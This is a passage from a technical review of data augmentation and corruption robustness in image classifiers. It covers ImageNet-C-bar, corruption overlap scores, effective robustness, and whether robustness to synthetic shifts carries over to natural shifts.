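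The effect of adding an operation to a scheme depends on the corruption. Adding sideways shifts brought schemes closer to motion blur but had little effect on their distance to impulse noise, while adding solarisation, which like impulse noise puts bright pixels into an image, brought them closer to impulse noise but had little effect on their distance to motion blur. Schemes with more operations produce more varied images, but this variety does not fully explain the reductions in distance and error. If it did, adding any operation should bring a scheme closer to every corruption.

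Another of their experiments controls for variety more directly. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on fixed subsets. About 100 of the closest transformations were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, which normally generates about five million. A random subset needed about 1,000 to match ordinary AugMix. Choosing the closest transformations improved performance by only about one percentage point, whereas choosing the farthest reduced it by about five. So similar images don't need to appear often in training, but a network does worse if none appear.

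### An equally hard test with different corruptions

If augmentations work because they resemble the test corruptions, their benefit should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to check this. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, noise and patterns that hide parts of the image, and assembled candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions at five severities each. They kept only candidates on which the average error of a network with default training matched its average error on ImageNet-C to within 1%. Without this condition, a search for dissimilar corruptions would tend to pick the harshest ones.

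They then measured how far each new corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C, this time using the distance between averages because they were comparing two corruptions. The ten corruptions that contributed most to the total distance became ImageNet-C-bar, which includes checkerboards, sparkles, concentric sine waves and the distortion of light through rippling water. They chose this procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed, so they could not have picked corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

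The table shows plain error rates for a ResNet-50, rather than mCE, and how much each method reduces error relative to default training. Besides the methods described above, it includes Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training photographs in other visual styles; ANT, which trains on noise that another network learns to make harmful; and DeepAugment, which distorts images by altering the internal features of an image-processing network.

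| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
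| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar AugMix is ahead by more than four points and Patch Gaussian is barely better than default training. The original benchmark therefore wouldn't help anyone choose between the two methods for use on unknown corruptions.

Patch Gaussian breaks the ban by training on Gaussian noise, so it isn't a fair test of whether the ban works. Mintun and colleagues deliberately left such overlaps in. AugMix is a better test because its designers removed everything they thought might overlap. It still loses about 40% of its improvement when the corruptions change, a difference well outside the variation between training runs. On the CIFAR-10 versions of the two benchmarks, AugMix keeps about 70% of its improvement, with an error of 11.1% on the old corruptions and 16.0%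 on the new ones, against about 27% on both for default training.

ImageNet-C-bar is as hard as ImageNet-C for one network with default training, but it might still be harder for better networks in general. Mintun and colleagues therefore tested five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. Three had lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C: a vision transformer (44.5% to 41.1%), ResNeSt (44.4% to 41.6%) and EfficientNet (55.7% to 53.4%). Error was almost unchanged for Noisy Student (52.1% to 52.2%) and rose slightly, from 38.1% to 39.2%, for a model pretrained on a huge collection of web images, which may already contain similar corruptions. Five models are not many, and their training was not entirely free of augmentation. But they don't show the consistent losses seen in the table, so the new corruptions are probably not just harder.

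### What broad augmentations keep

In the same table, however, DeepAugment with AugMix has the lowest error on both benchmarks, and it reduces error on unfamiliar corruptions by 9.4 points, more than Patch Gaussian does on familiar ones. Methods that produce a wide range of images generally kept more of their benefit on unfamiliar corruptions than methods built around noise. Stylized-ImageNet is an exception and kept only a third.

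The minimal sample distance suggests that breadth helps because a scheme with more kinds of transformation is more likely to include something close to a corruption nobody anticipated. The subset experiment suggests that the extra, irrelevant transformations do little harm. On this view, augmentation works only by training on images that resemble the test. A user who will mostly encounter motion blur benefits from AugMix's improvement on motion blur, if it carries over to real camera shake. But an average over 15 corruptions does not measure robustness to corruptions in general.

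Even the improvement on ImageNet-C-bar depends heavily on two corruptions. Every augmentation method helped with blue-noise samples, where AugMix reduced the error from 68.6% to 43.2%. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise and may be in the set only because their distance measure didn't capture the resemblance. AutoAugment did well on checkerboards, perhaps because its geometric operations leave empty areas in the image. Without these two corruptions, the error is 57.4% for default training, 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 54.3% for AugMix. AugMix's advantage over default training is then 3.1 points, about a third of its advantage on ImageNet-C.

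The distance also gave the wrong prediction for AutoAugment on fog. And it cannot account for Stylized-ImageNet, whose repainted photographs look nothing like the corruptions in either benchmark. Mintun and colleagues think training on it mostly helps against fine-grained distortions of texture, which are more common in ImageNet-C. So a small distance is a reason to suspect that a gain won't generalise, but a gain can also fail to generalise when the distance is large.

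### Overlap among the test corruptions

The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C also resemble one another, so a method can earn credit several times for learning to handle one kind of damage. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this without using a feature space. They define a model's robustness to a corruption as R = A_c / A_clean, its accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. They then train three identical networks, one on clean images only, one with corruption 1 added to half the images, and one with corruption 2 added to half. The overlap score is the larger of zero and

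½ · [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀)) ],

where R₂(m₁) is the robustness to corruption 2 of the network trained on corruption 1, and m₀ is the network trained on clean images.

For example, suppose training on defocus blur raises robustness to defocus blur from 0.4 to 0.8, while training on motion blur raises it to 0.7. Training on motion blur therefore gives 75% of the gain (0.3 out of 0.4). If the figure in the other direction is 65%, the overlap score is 0.7. A corruption has a score of 1 with itself, and two corruptions have a score of 0 if training on either doesn't improve robustness to the other.

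In ImageNet-C, the noises overlap strongly with each other, and so do texture-damaging corruptions in general (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression). Laugros and colleagues compared the eight corruptions with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) with the other seven. They also found two corruptions that overlap with none of the 15. "Border" paints over the edge of the image in a single shade, and "obstruction" does the same to a random square. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet.

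| Model | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four augmentation methods gained most on the overlapping group, which makes up more than half of the benchmark. Three of them did worse than the standard network on border and obstruction. DeepAugment was the best of the four on the benchmark's own corruptions and the worst on these two.

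Obstruction closely resembles Cutout, which Hendrycks and colleagues removed from AugMix as a precaution. If obstruction has no overlap with ImageNet-C, that exclusion was probably unnecessary. Their results support this, because Cutout alone slightly raised the average error on CIFAR-10-C, from 29.0% to 30.2%. A developer who excludes operations by name can therefore reject harmless ones and miss relevant ones, such as sideways shifts.

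The strong overlap between noises seems to contradict Geirhos and colleagues, whose networks could not transfer from one noise to another. The difference might arise because the experiments used different kinds and strengths of noise, or because Geirhos and colleagues also converted images to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. Either way, a developer cannot safely judge overlap by eye. The two noises in the 2018 experiments look much alike to people, yet networks did not transfer between them. Patch Gaussian, however, is close to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels and so behaves more like noise.

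### Treating transformations as a dataset

Mintun and colleagues propose treating corruption robustness as a second learning problem on top of image classification, with augmentations as the training set and corruptions as the test set. Both sets are tiny, since ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions and several augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic operations. With so few examples, standard machine learning practice would call for separate training, validation and test sets.

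A developer would train with any augmentations, tune the method on one set of corruptions, and report results on a dissimilar set. Both sets can use the same ImageNet validation photographs, because only the transformations need to differ. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C were meant to help with tuning, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the other 15. For instance, speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble corruptions in the test set.

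This proposal makes the ban less important. If the final corruptions are really different from everything used before, training on Gaussian noise gives a developer little advantage, and there is no need to decide whether a sideways shift counts as blur. However, it is hard to find corruptions that are different enough, and once a test set is public, developers can design their next augmentation with it in mind.

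### Held-out corruptions in 2025 and 2026

Data augmentation is still a dominant approach to corruption robustness, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), but researchers do not agree on how to hold out corruptions. Some no longer separate the four extra corruptions from the other 15. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) averages its robustness score over all 19, and *SwordBench* (2026) describes ImageNet-C as having 19 corruptions.

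*BIRD* (2025), which describes a way to transfer robustness from one network to another, does keep the training and test corruptions separate. It trains the first network on the 15 standard corruptions and tests the second on the other four. But if those four are as similar to the 15 as Mintun and colleagues believe, success on them is weak evidence of robustness to anything new. *Uniformity First* (2025), on adapting a model to corrupted images at test time, comes closer to the proposed split. It uses four ImageNet-C corruptions, one from each category, to choose hyperparameters, and evaluates on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar.

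*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent comparison because it reports results on both sets of corruptions for many augmentation methods. The table shows some of its accuracies on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each accuracy is the best of three runs. Random Erasing covers a random patch of the image, Mixup blends two images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength.

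| Augmentation | Original 15 corruptions | C-bar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.1% | 46.7% |
| Random Erasing | 48.8% | 52.3% |
| Random Erasing and noise | 62.4% | 55.9% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| AugMix | 63.0% | 58.3% |
| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise | 71.2% | 61.3% |

Siedel and colleagues followed the ban for noise, leaving out every type that appears in the test sets. Even so, adding noise to Random Erasing raised accuracy by 13.6 points on the original corruptions and by only 3.6 on the C-bar corruptions, as would be expected if the permitted noises substitute for the banned ones. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because TrivialAugment draws on the same operations as AutoAugment, including the contrast and brightness changes that Hendrycks and colleagues removed for overlapping with the test.

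Random Erasing shows the opposite pattern. By itself it adds 0.7 points on the original corruptions and 5.6 on the C-bar ones. Mixup and CutMix together also gain more than twice as much on C-bar as on the original corruptions. This is likely because the CIFAR version of C-bar includes checkerboards, lines and sparkles, which hide parts of the image much as an erased patch does. Mintun and colleagues chose these corruptions to differ from ImageNet-C, which doesn't guarantee that they differ from every augmentation a developer might use. They work fairly well as a held-out set for AugMix and noise, but a developer who uses Random Erasing has probably trained on something similar and would need different corruptions for a fair test.

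## Does robustness to synthetic shifts carry over to natural ones?

The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar were new to AugMix, but they were artificial changes to ImageNet photographs. Photographs from a new camera or country differ from the training data in ways that no corruption imitates, so a network that is robust to noise and blur may be no more accurate on them. In 2020, two groups of researchers came to opposite conclusions about whether robustness to synthetic shifts carries over to natural ones. Both studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and much of their disagreement comes from the natural shifts they chose.

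### Effective and relative robustness

A model can do better on a shifted test set simply because it is a better classifier overall. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β(x) gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. They estimate it by fitting a line to models trained without any method for improving robustness.

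They also define relative robustness, which compares a model f′ trained with such a method to the same model f trained without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

For example, suppose ordinary models follow β(x) = 1.2x − 28, with accuracies in percent, and someone tries three methods on a network with 80% standard accuracy.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
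|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 68 | 68 | 0 | – |
| Method A | 85 | 74 | 74 | 0 | +6 |
| Method B | 70 | 60 | 56 | +4 | −8 |
| Method C | 80 | 72 | 68 | +4 | +4 |

Method A raises shifted accuracy by six points, but any other method that raised standard accuracy to 85% would do the same. Method B has higher shifted accuracy than other networks with a standard accuracy of 70%, but a user would be better off with the original network. Only method C has a positive score on both measures, as Taori and colleagues require of a useful method.

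### Why ordinary models fall on a line

Effective robustness only makes sense if standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well, which it does on ImageNet. For the 78 ordinary models that Taori and colleagues tested, the fit has an r² of 1.00 (rounded) on ImageNetV2 and 0.95 on ObjectNet.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern well beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to modern neural networks, and plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy. The points lie closest to a straight line after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

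Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + b,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fit has an R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for synthetic fog on CIFAR-10 and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Longer training, different hyperparameters or more data from the same distribution moved a model along the line, but not off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the input x have d dimensions and follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θᵀx. Its accuracy is

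acc₁ = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)).

Now suppose that the shift changes μ to αμ + κΔ and σ to γσ, where Δ is a random direction of length one. Substituting these values gives

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + (κ/(γσ)) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖).

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically around 1/√d, so the term nearly vanishes when d is large. This leaves a line with slope α/γ, which doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained. With a slope of 0.7, a standard accuracy of 90% gives a shifted accuracy of about 81.5%, and 80% gives about 72%.

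The argument assumes that θ is unrelated to Δ. Miller and colleagues point out that pretraining on other data can break this assumption and put the model above the line, because the data may contain information about the shift. Presumably a developer who knows about the shift can also get a model above the line by choosing an augmentation to match it.

On some datasets, there is little linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under shift. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals of Camelyon17 scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new hospital. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44. This rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images, as their theoretical model predicts, because the shift then only rescales the existing variation. *Accuracy on the wrong line*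 (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the correlation negative, so that models with better standard accuracy do worse under the shift. Effective robustness has no reliable baseline in these cases. Even a good fit doesn't guarantee that a benchmark would expose a reliance on spurious features.

### The 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Eighty-six of the models used a method intended to improve robustness, such as special data augmentation. The synthetic tests included 38 corruptions and several adversarial attacks, which make very small changes to an image's pixels, chosen to make the classifier fail. The seven natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

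Many of the robustness methods worked on the synthetic tests. Among non-standard models, however, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which means it accounts for about 6% of the variation. For robustness to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Several models were highly robust to corruptions but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2. Results on the other natural shifts were similar.

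These correlations describe the models and methods of 2020. They also partly reflect a lack of variation, since almost every model lay very close to the ImageNetV2 line, and noise can easily hide a correlation with something that barely varies. But this lack of variation also counts against the robustness methods, because a method that worked on ImageNetV2 would have moved models away from the line.

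Robustness to a single corruption can also predict natural robustness better than an average over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues found higher correlations for brightness and Gaussian blur, although no single corruption was a consistent predictor. A corruption that helps predict which models will do well isn't necessarily a useful augmentation. Training on brightness changes or Gaussian blur didn't produce substantial effective robustness on shifts between datasets.

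### Exceptions to the pattern

Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped on several natural shifts, and it did so inconsistently. On shifts between datasets, a network trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points and networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5, but a network trained on 300 million images from Google had −0.23. On ImageNetV2, extra data at best reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

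Effective robustness does not seem to depend on the number of training images. When Taori and colleagues trained on as little as a thirty-second of the images in each ImageNet class, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same. Cutting the number of classes did not change it either. More of the same data moves a model along the line, though data from other sources can sometimes lift it above. Taori and colleagues caution that more images might improve effective robustness only in datasets larger than ImageNet.

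Another exception involves video, where a classifier may label one frame correctly and an almost identical neighbouring frame incorrectly. Taori and colleagues measured this by scoring each classifier on the worst frame in a group of about 20. Networks trained on adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But, much like method B in the example, their standard accuracy was so low that relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points for the ResNet-50 models.

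The largest exception for an augmentation method is DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. This dataset contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

### ImageNet-R and real blur

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R and DeepAugment, and argued against the conclusion that synthetic robustness fails to transfer. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images from 200 classes, mostly found on Flickr. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier has seen few images like those in ImageNet-R.

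They also collected 1,000 blurry photographs, called Real Blurry Images, by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". These can be compared directly with the four artificial blurs in ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50 trained in different ways.

| Training | Standard ImageNet | ImageNet-R | Artificial blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.9% | 63.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
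| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62.1% | 62% | 56.9% |
| Style transfer | 25.4% | 58.5% | 61% | 56.7% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 58.9% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 57.8% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 24.2% | 53.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 46.2% | 68.6% | 74% | 71.6% |

The networks rank in nearly the same order in both blur columns. Of the methods Hendrycks and colleagues tested, every one that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on real blur. They conclude that ImageNet-C can track robustness to real corruptions.

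The improvement is much smaller on real photographs, though. DeepAugment with AugMix reduces the error by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur. A developer who relied on ImageNet-C would correctly pick this method, but would expect almost three times the benefit it gives on real blur. With only 1,000 real images, differences of a point or less in the last column are too small to be reliable.

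### Different measures or different shifts?

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly compare raw error rates, while Taori and colleagues control for standard accuracy. This difference can't fully explain the groups' disagreement, because it doesn't account for the results for DeepAugment with AugMix. The combination slightly increased the error on standard ImageNet, so its gains could not have come from better standard accuracy. On ImageNet-R, it lowered the raw error by 10.7 points, close to the effective robustness of 11.2 that Taori and colleagues calculated.

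The choice of measure matters more for DeepFashion Remixed, another dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, in which the model identifies items of clothing under changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the item is hidden. AugMix raised the average score under these shifts from 55.1 to 57.3 (higher is better), but it also raised the score without a shift from 77.6 to 80.4. On this dataset, AugMix probably just produced a better classifier, as Hendrycks and colleagues also conclude, but a reader who compared only the shifted scores would credit it with robustness.

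Whether robustness carries over depends far more on which natural shift is tested. In StreetView StoreFronts, also from Hendrycks and colleagues, a network learns to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts. Without special augmentation, its error rises from 27.2% in North America to 56.7% in France. AugMix lowers the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raises it to 59.1%. Combining the two raises accuracy on ImageNet-A only from 2.2% to 3.9%.

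The two groups largely agree on the measurements but disagree about what to conclude from them. The results on ImageNet-R and real blur refute the claim that augmentation can never help on natural shifts, but they don't show that a good score on ImageNet-C predicts robustness to natural shifts in general. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves found no method that helped consistently.

### Does it matter how similar the shifts are?

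Transfer might depend on how closely the synthetic shift resembles the natural one. Artificial blur looks like real blur, and robustness to one carries over to the other. Adversarial training prepares a network for tiny changes between images, and it had an effect on neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, which no pixel-level operation imitates. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation mainly makes networks less dependent on texture, which would explain why it helps with paintings but not with French shopfronts.

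*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) generalises this idea. In its framework, each image comes from a process that depends on attributes such as shape, colour and lighting. An augmentation is an attempt to imitate this process, and it helps to the extent that it does so accurately.

The evidence that similarity matters is suggestive, but some results don't fit well. On ImageNet-R, which includes many paintings, training with style transfer gives an error only 0.4 points lower than AugMix and 0.7 points higher than DeepAugment, even though style transfer repaints photographs in artistic styles and DeepAugment's images look nothing like paintings. Perhaps any augmentation that disrupts texture helps, in which case the similarity that matters is in which features the network learns to ignore rather than in how the images look to people.

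Unlike Mintun and colleagues, who used the minimal sample distance for corruptions, neither group measured the similarity between shifts before looking at the results. Once researchers know that robustness transfers between two shifts, they can easily find some resemblance between them.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

ImageNet-C may also predict natural robustness poorly because of its mix of corruptions, more than half of which are noises, blurs and similar damage to texture. To look for a better mix, Laugros and colleagues calculated the overlap score for every pair of 40 corruptions and grouped those with similar overlaps into six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial transformations, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions, and the sixth is a mixture.

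They then generated 1,000 random benchmarks for each combination of n categories and k corruptions per category. For each benchmark, they measured how strongly the robustness of 21 models on it correlated with their robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The table shows the average correlation over the five natural datasets.

| Synthetic benchmark | Number of corruptions | Average correlation |
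|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 from each | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 categories, 3 from each | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 categories, 2 from each | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 categories, 3 from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Covering more categories helps even when the number of corruptions stays the same, and six well-chosen corruptions slightly outperform the 15 in ImageNet-C. Balance between categories also matters. When Laugros and colleagues swapped corruptions so that some categories had many more than others, the average correlation for benchmarks of 12 corruptions fell from 0.740 to as low as 0.680.

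The improvement over ImageNet-C is modest on average and varies by dataset. On ImageNet-R, the correlation rises from 0.565 to 0.707 with the largest balanced benchmarks. On ImageNetV2, it falls from 0.857 to 0.785, and Laugros and colleagues don't know why.

The correlation of 0.857 between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 is much higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, and the difference in measures probably does matter here. Laugros and colleagues define robustness as the drop in accuracy, which still depends on standard accuracy. If x is standard accuracy in per cent, and a group of models follows the line 1.2x − 28 on a natural shift and 1.5x − 60 on a synthetic one, the drops are 28 − 0.2x and 60 − 0.5x. More accurate models have smaller drops on both shifts, so the drops are perfectly correlated even though every model has an effective robustness of zero.

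Laugros and colleagues recognise that drops in accuracy are comparable only between models with similar standard accuracies, and they say that their models meet this condition. But the models range from a ResNet-18 to a very large network pretrained on extra data, so differences in standard accuracy probably explain some of the correlation. Their results support the claim that a balanced benchmark is preferable to an unbalanced one more strongly than the claim that either predicts effective robustness.

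### A comparison of 26 algorithms

A more recent study by Jeon, Choi and colleagues, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), appears to support transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. They compared 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets. They report that simple augmentations such as AugMix performed best overall on both synthetic and real data, and that methods that help with one kind of shift tend to help with others.

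However, they constructed 165 of the 168 pairs by choosing which images to include. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they might make hair colour correlate with gender in training and remove the correlation in the test set. They could also leave one hair colour out of training, make it rare, or combine several such shifts. The images are unmodified, but the researchers know exactly what differs, as with the translation corpus whose long sentences were held back for testing. The other three pairs come from iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the satellite dataset fMoW, and nobody designed their shifts in this way.

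The table shows the average accuracy of a plain ResNet-18 and five families of methods, with separate averages for the constructed pairs and the three natural pairs. De-biasing methods are designed to ignore spurious features, and worst-case methods give more weight to groups on which the model does badly. Single-domain methods mostly create more varied training images or features. The invariance methods are IRM and two versions of a related method.

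| Method | Constructed, from scratch | Constructed, pretrained | Natural, from scratch | Natural, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Simple augmentation | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| De-biasing | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Worst-case | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Single-domain | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Invariance | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |

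When networks are trained from scratch, simple augmentation clearly leads on the synthetic shifts but does worse than the plain network on the natural ones. Most of this loss comes from Camelyon17, where accuracy falls from 82.8% to 74.2%. Miller and colleagues found that results on the new hospital vary enormously between similar models, so the drop may be weak evidence about augmentation. With ImageNet pretraining, augmentation also leads on the natural shifts, but its half-point lead over the single-domain methods is within the reported uncertainty.

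Jeon and colleagues' design also differs from that of Taori and colleagues in ways that favour augmentation. Jeon and colleagues compare raw accuracy, and on the constructed datasets augmentation improved accuracy even without a shift. Some of augmentation's lead may therefore come from better standard accuracy, as with method A. The constructed training sets also have only 49 to 1,600 images in the main experiments, while ImageNet has more than a million. Augmentation probably helps most when there are few original images.

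Jeon and colleagues give good evidence that simple augmentation is a strong choice across many constructed shifts, especially with little data. But they used only three natural test sets and didn't control for standard accuracy, so their results don't overturn the weak correlations reported in 2020.

### Current vision and multimodal models

The most direct recent comparisons are about segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of an image. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares models' performance on artificially corrupted street scenes with their performance on ACDC, a set of real street scenes photographed at night and in fog, rain and snow. The two correlate at 0.782 to 0.858 for accuracy averaged over classes and 0.688 to 0.767 for accuracy over all pixels. The paper concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reasonable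 proxy.

These correlations are between raw accuracies, so they have the same weakness as correlations between drops. A model that segments clear street scenes better will probably segment foggy and corrupted ones better too. The correlations may help someone choose among existing models, but they don't show that making a model more robust to artificial corruptions would make it more robust to real weather.

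*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the comparison for individual corruptions and finds a strong correlation with ACDC for artificial snow, but only a weak one for artificial fog and brightness changes. Similarity doesn't easily explain the weak correlations, because ACDC contains real fog and large changes in light. If the comparison used a single score for all of ACDC, comparing artificial fog with the foggy scenes alone would test the similarity explanation better. Either way, the weak correlations cast some doubt on the benchmark's conclusion that researchers no longer need to collect images with real shifts.

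Results for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, are harder to interpret. Jeon and colleagues tested several without any training on the task. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 88.2% on the constructed shifts and 24.0% on the three natural datasets, and GPT-4o averaged 82.6% and 45.2%. The models may do worse on the natural datasets simply because they lack specialised knowledge, since those tasks involve many animal species and tumour tissue, whereas the constructed ones involve things like the shape of an object. Both models are also old by now.

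*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 newer models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families on questions about images, under 133 settings of synthetic changes. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) notes that research on such models still largely follows earlier work on image corruptions.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) instead tests 22 vision-language models on harder changes in content, including ImageNet-A and images with misleading text written over them. It finds that SigLIP2 models do best overall, while CLIP models lose a lot of accuracy on images designed to mislead them through their associations with language. Because the two benchmarks use different tasks and largely different model families, their scores can't establish whether the models that best withstand blur and noise also best handle unfamiliar content. Repeating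 the 2020 comparison would require running the same models on both kinds of test. It would also require a new baseline, because Taori and colleagues could fit their line to models trained only on ImageNet, whereas current multimodal models have no common training set.

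## How much does prior knowledge help on natural shifts?

Developers can't generate a new hospital's slides from a formula, as they can with rotated digits, but they often know something about what will change. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ruled out using such knowledge on the two MNIST datasets but consider it sensible on domains that arise from natural processes. They expect augmentation to matter most when it can approximate some of the variation between domains. However, they used the same general-purpose augmentations on all five of their natural datasets, so their experiments don't show how much a developer would gain from more specific knowledge.

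To use such knowledge, a developer has to identify how the domains differ, decide which differences are irrelevant to the label, and find an operation that changes only those features of the image. An error at any step can reduce accuracy.

### General-purpose augmentations help unevenly

For *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, a team at DeepMind trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Four show simple objects in controlled settings, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. For each dataset, the team chose a label and one other attribute, such as colour or hospital. They then made the attribute correlate with the label only in training, made some of its values rare in training, or left some values out of training. Leaving values out corresponds to testing on a new hospital or camera.

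No method was best in every case. When the attribute correlated with the label, CycleGAN did best. It is a network that learns to change the attribute in an image, for instance by recolouring an object. When some attribute values were rare, pretraining on ImageNet did best. Pretraining was also among the best methods overall when values were missing, but on Camelyon17 it did worse than augmentation and DANN, which trains a network to learn features that can't be used to identify the domain.

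The team also tested individual operations from RandAugment, an augmentation method that applies randomly chosen operations from a fixed list. Inverting the colours helped on two of the datasets of simple objects but hurt on the other two and on iWildCam. Changing the colours helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17. The team's explanation is that when an operation imitates no real variation, the network uses capacity to learn an unnecessary invariance.

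The choice of label also matters. On dSprites, a set of simple coloured shapes, every method could predict the colour of a shape that was missing from the training data. Predicting the shape when the colour was new was harder, and performance varied between methods. A developer therefore needs to know how an attribute relates to the task, not just be familiar with the images.

When the DeepMind team shrank the training set, hand-designed augmentations did poorly. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, simple augmentation did well with very few training images. The two studies constructed their shifts on different datasets, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical. The DeepMind team concluded that nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone, and recommended focusing on cases where something is known about the shift.

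### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

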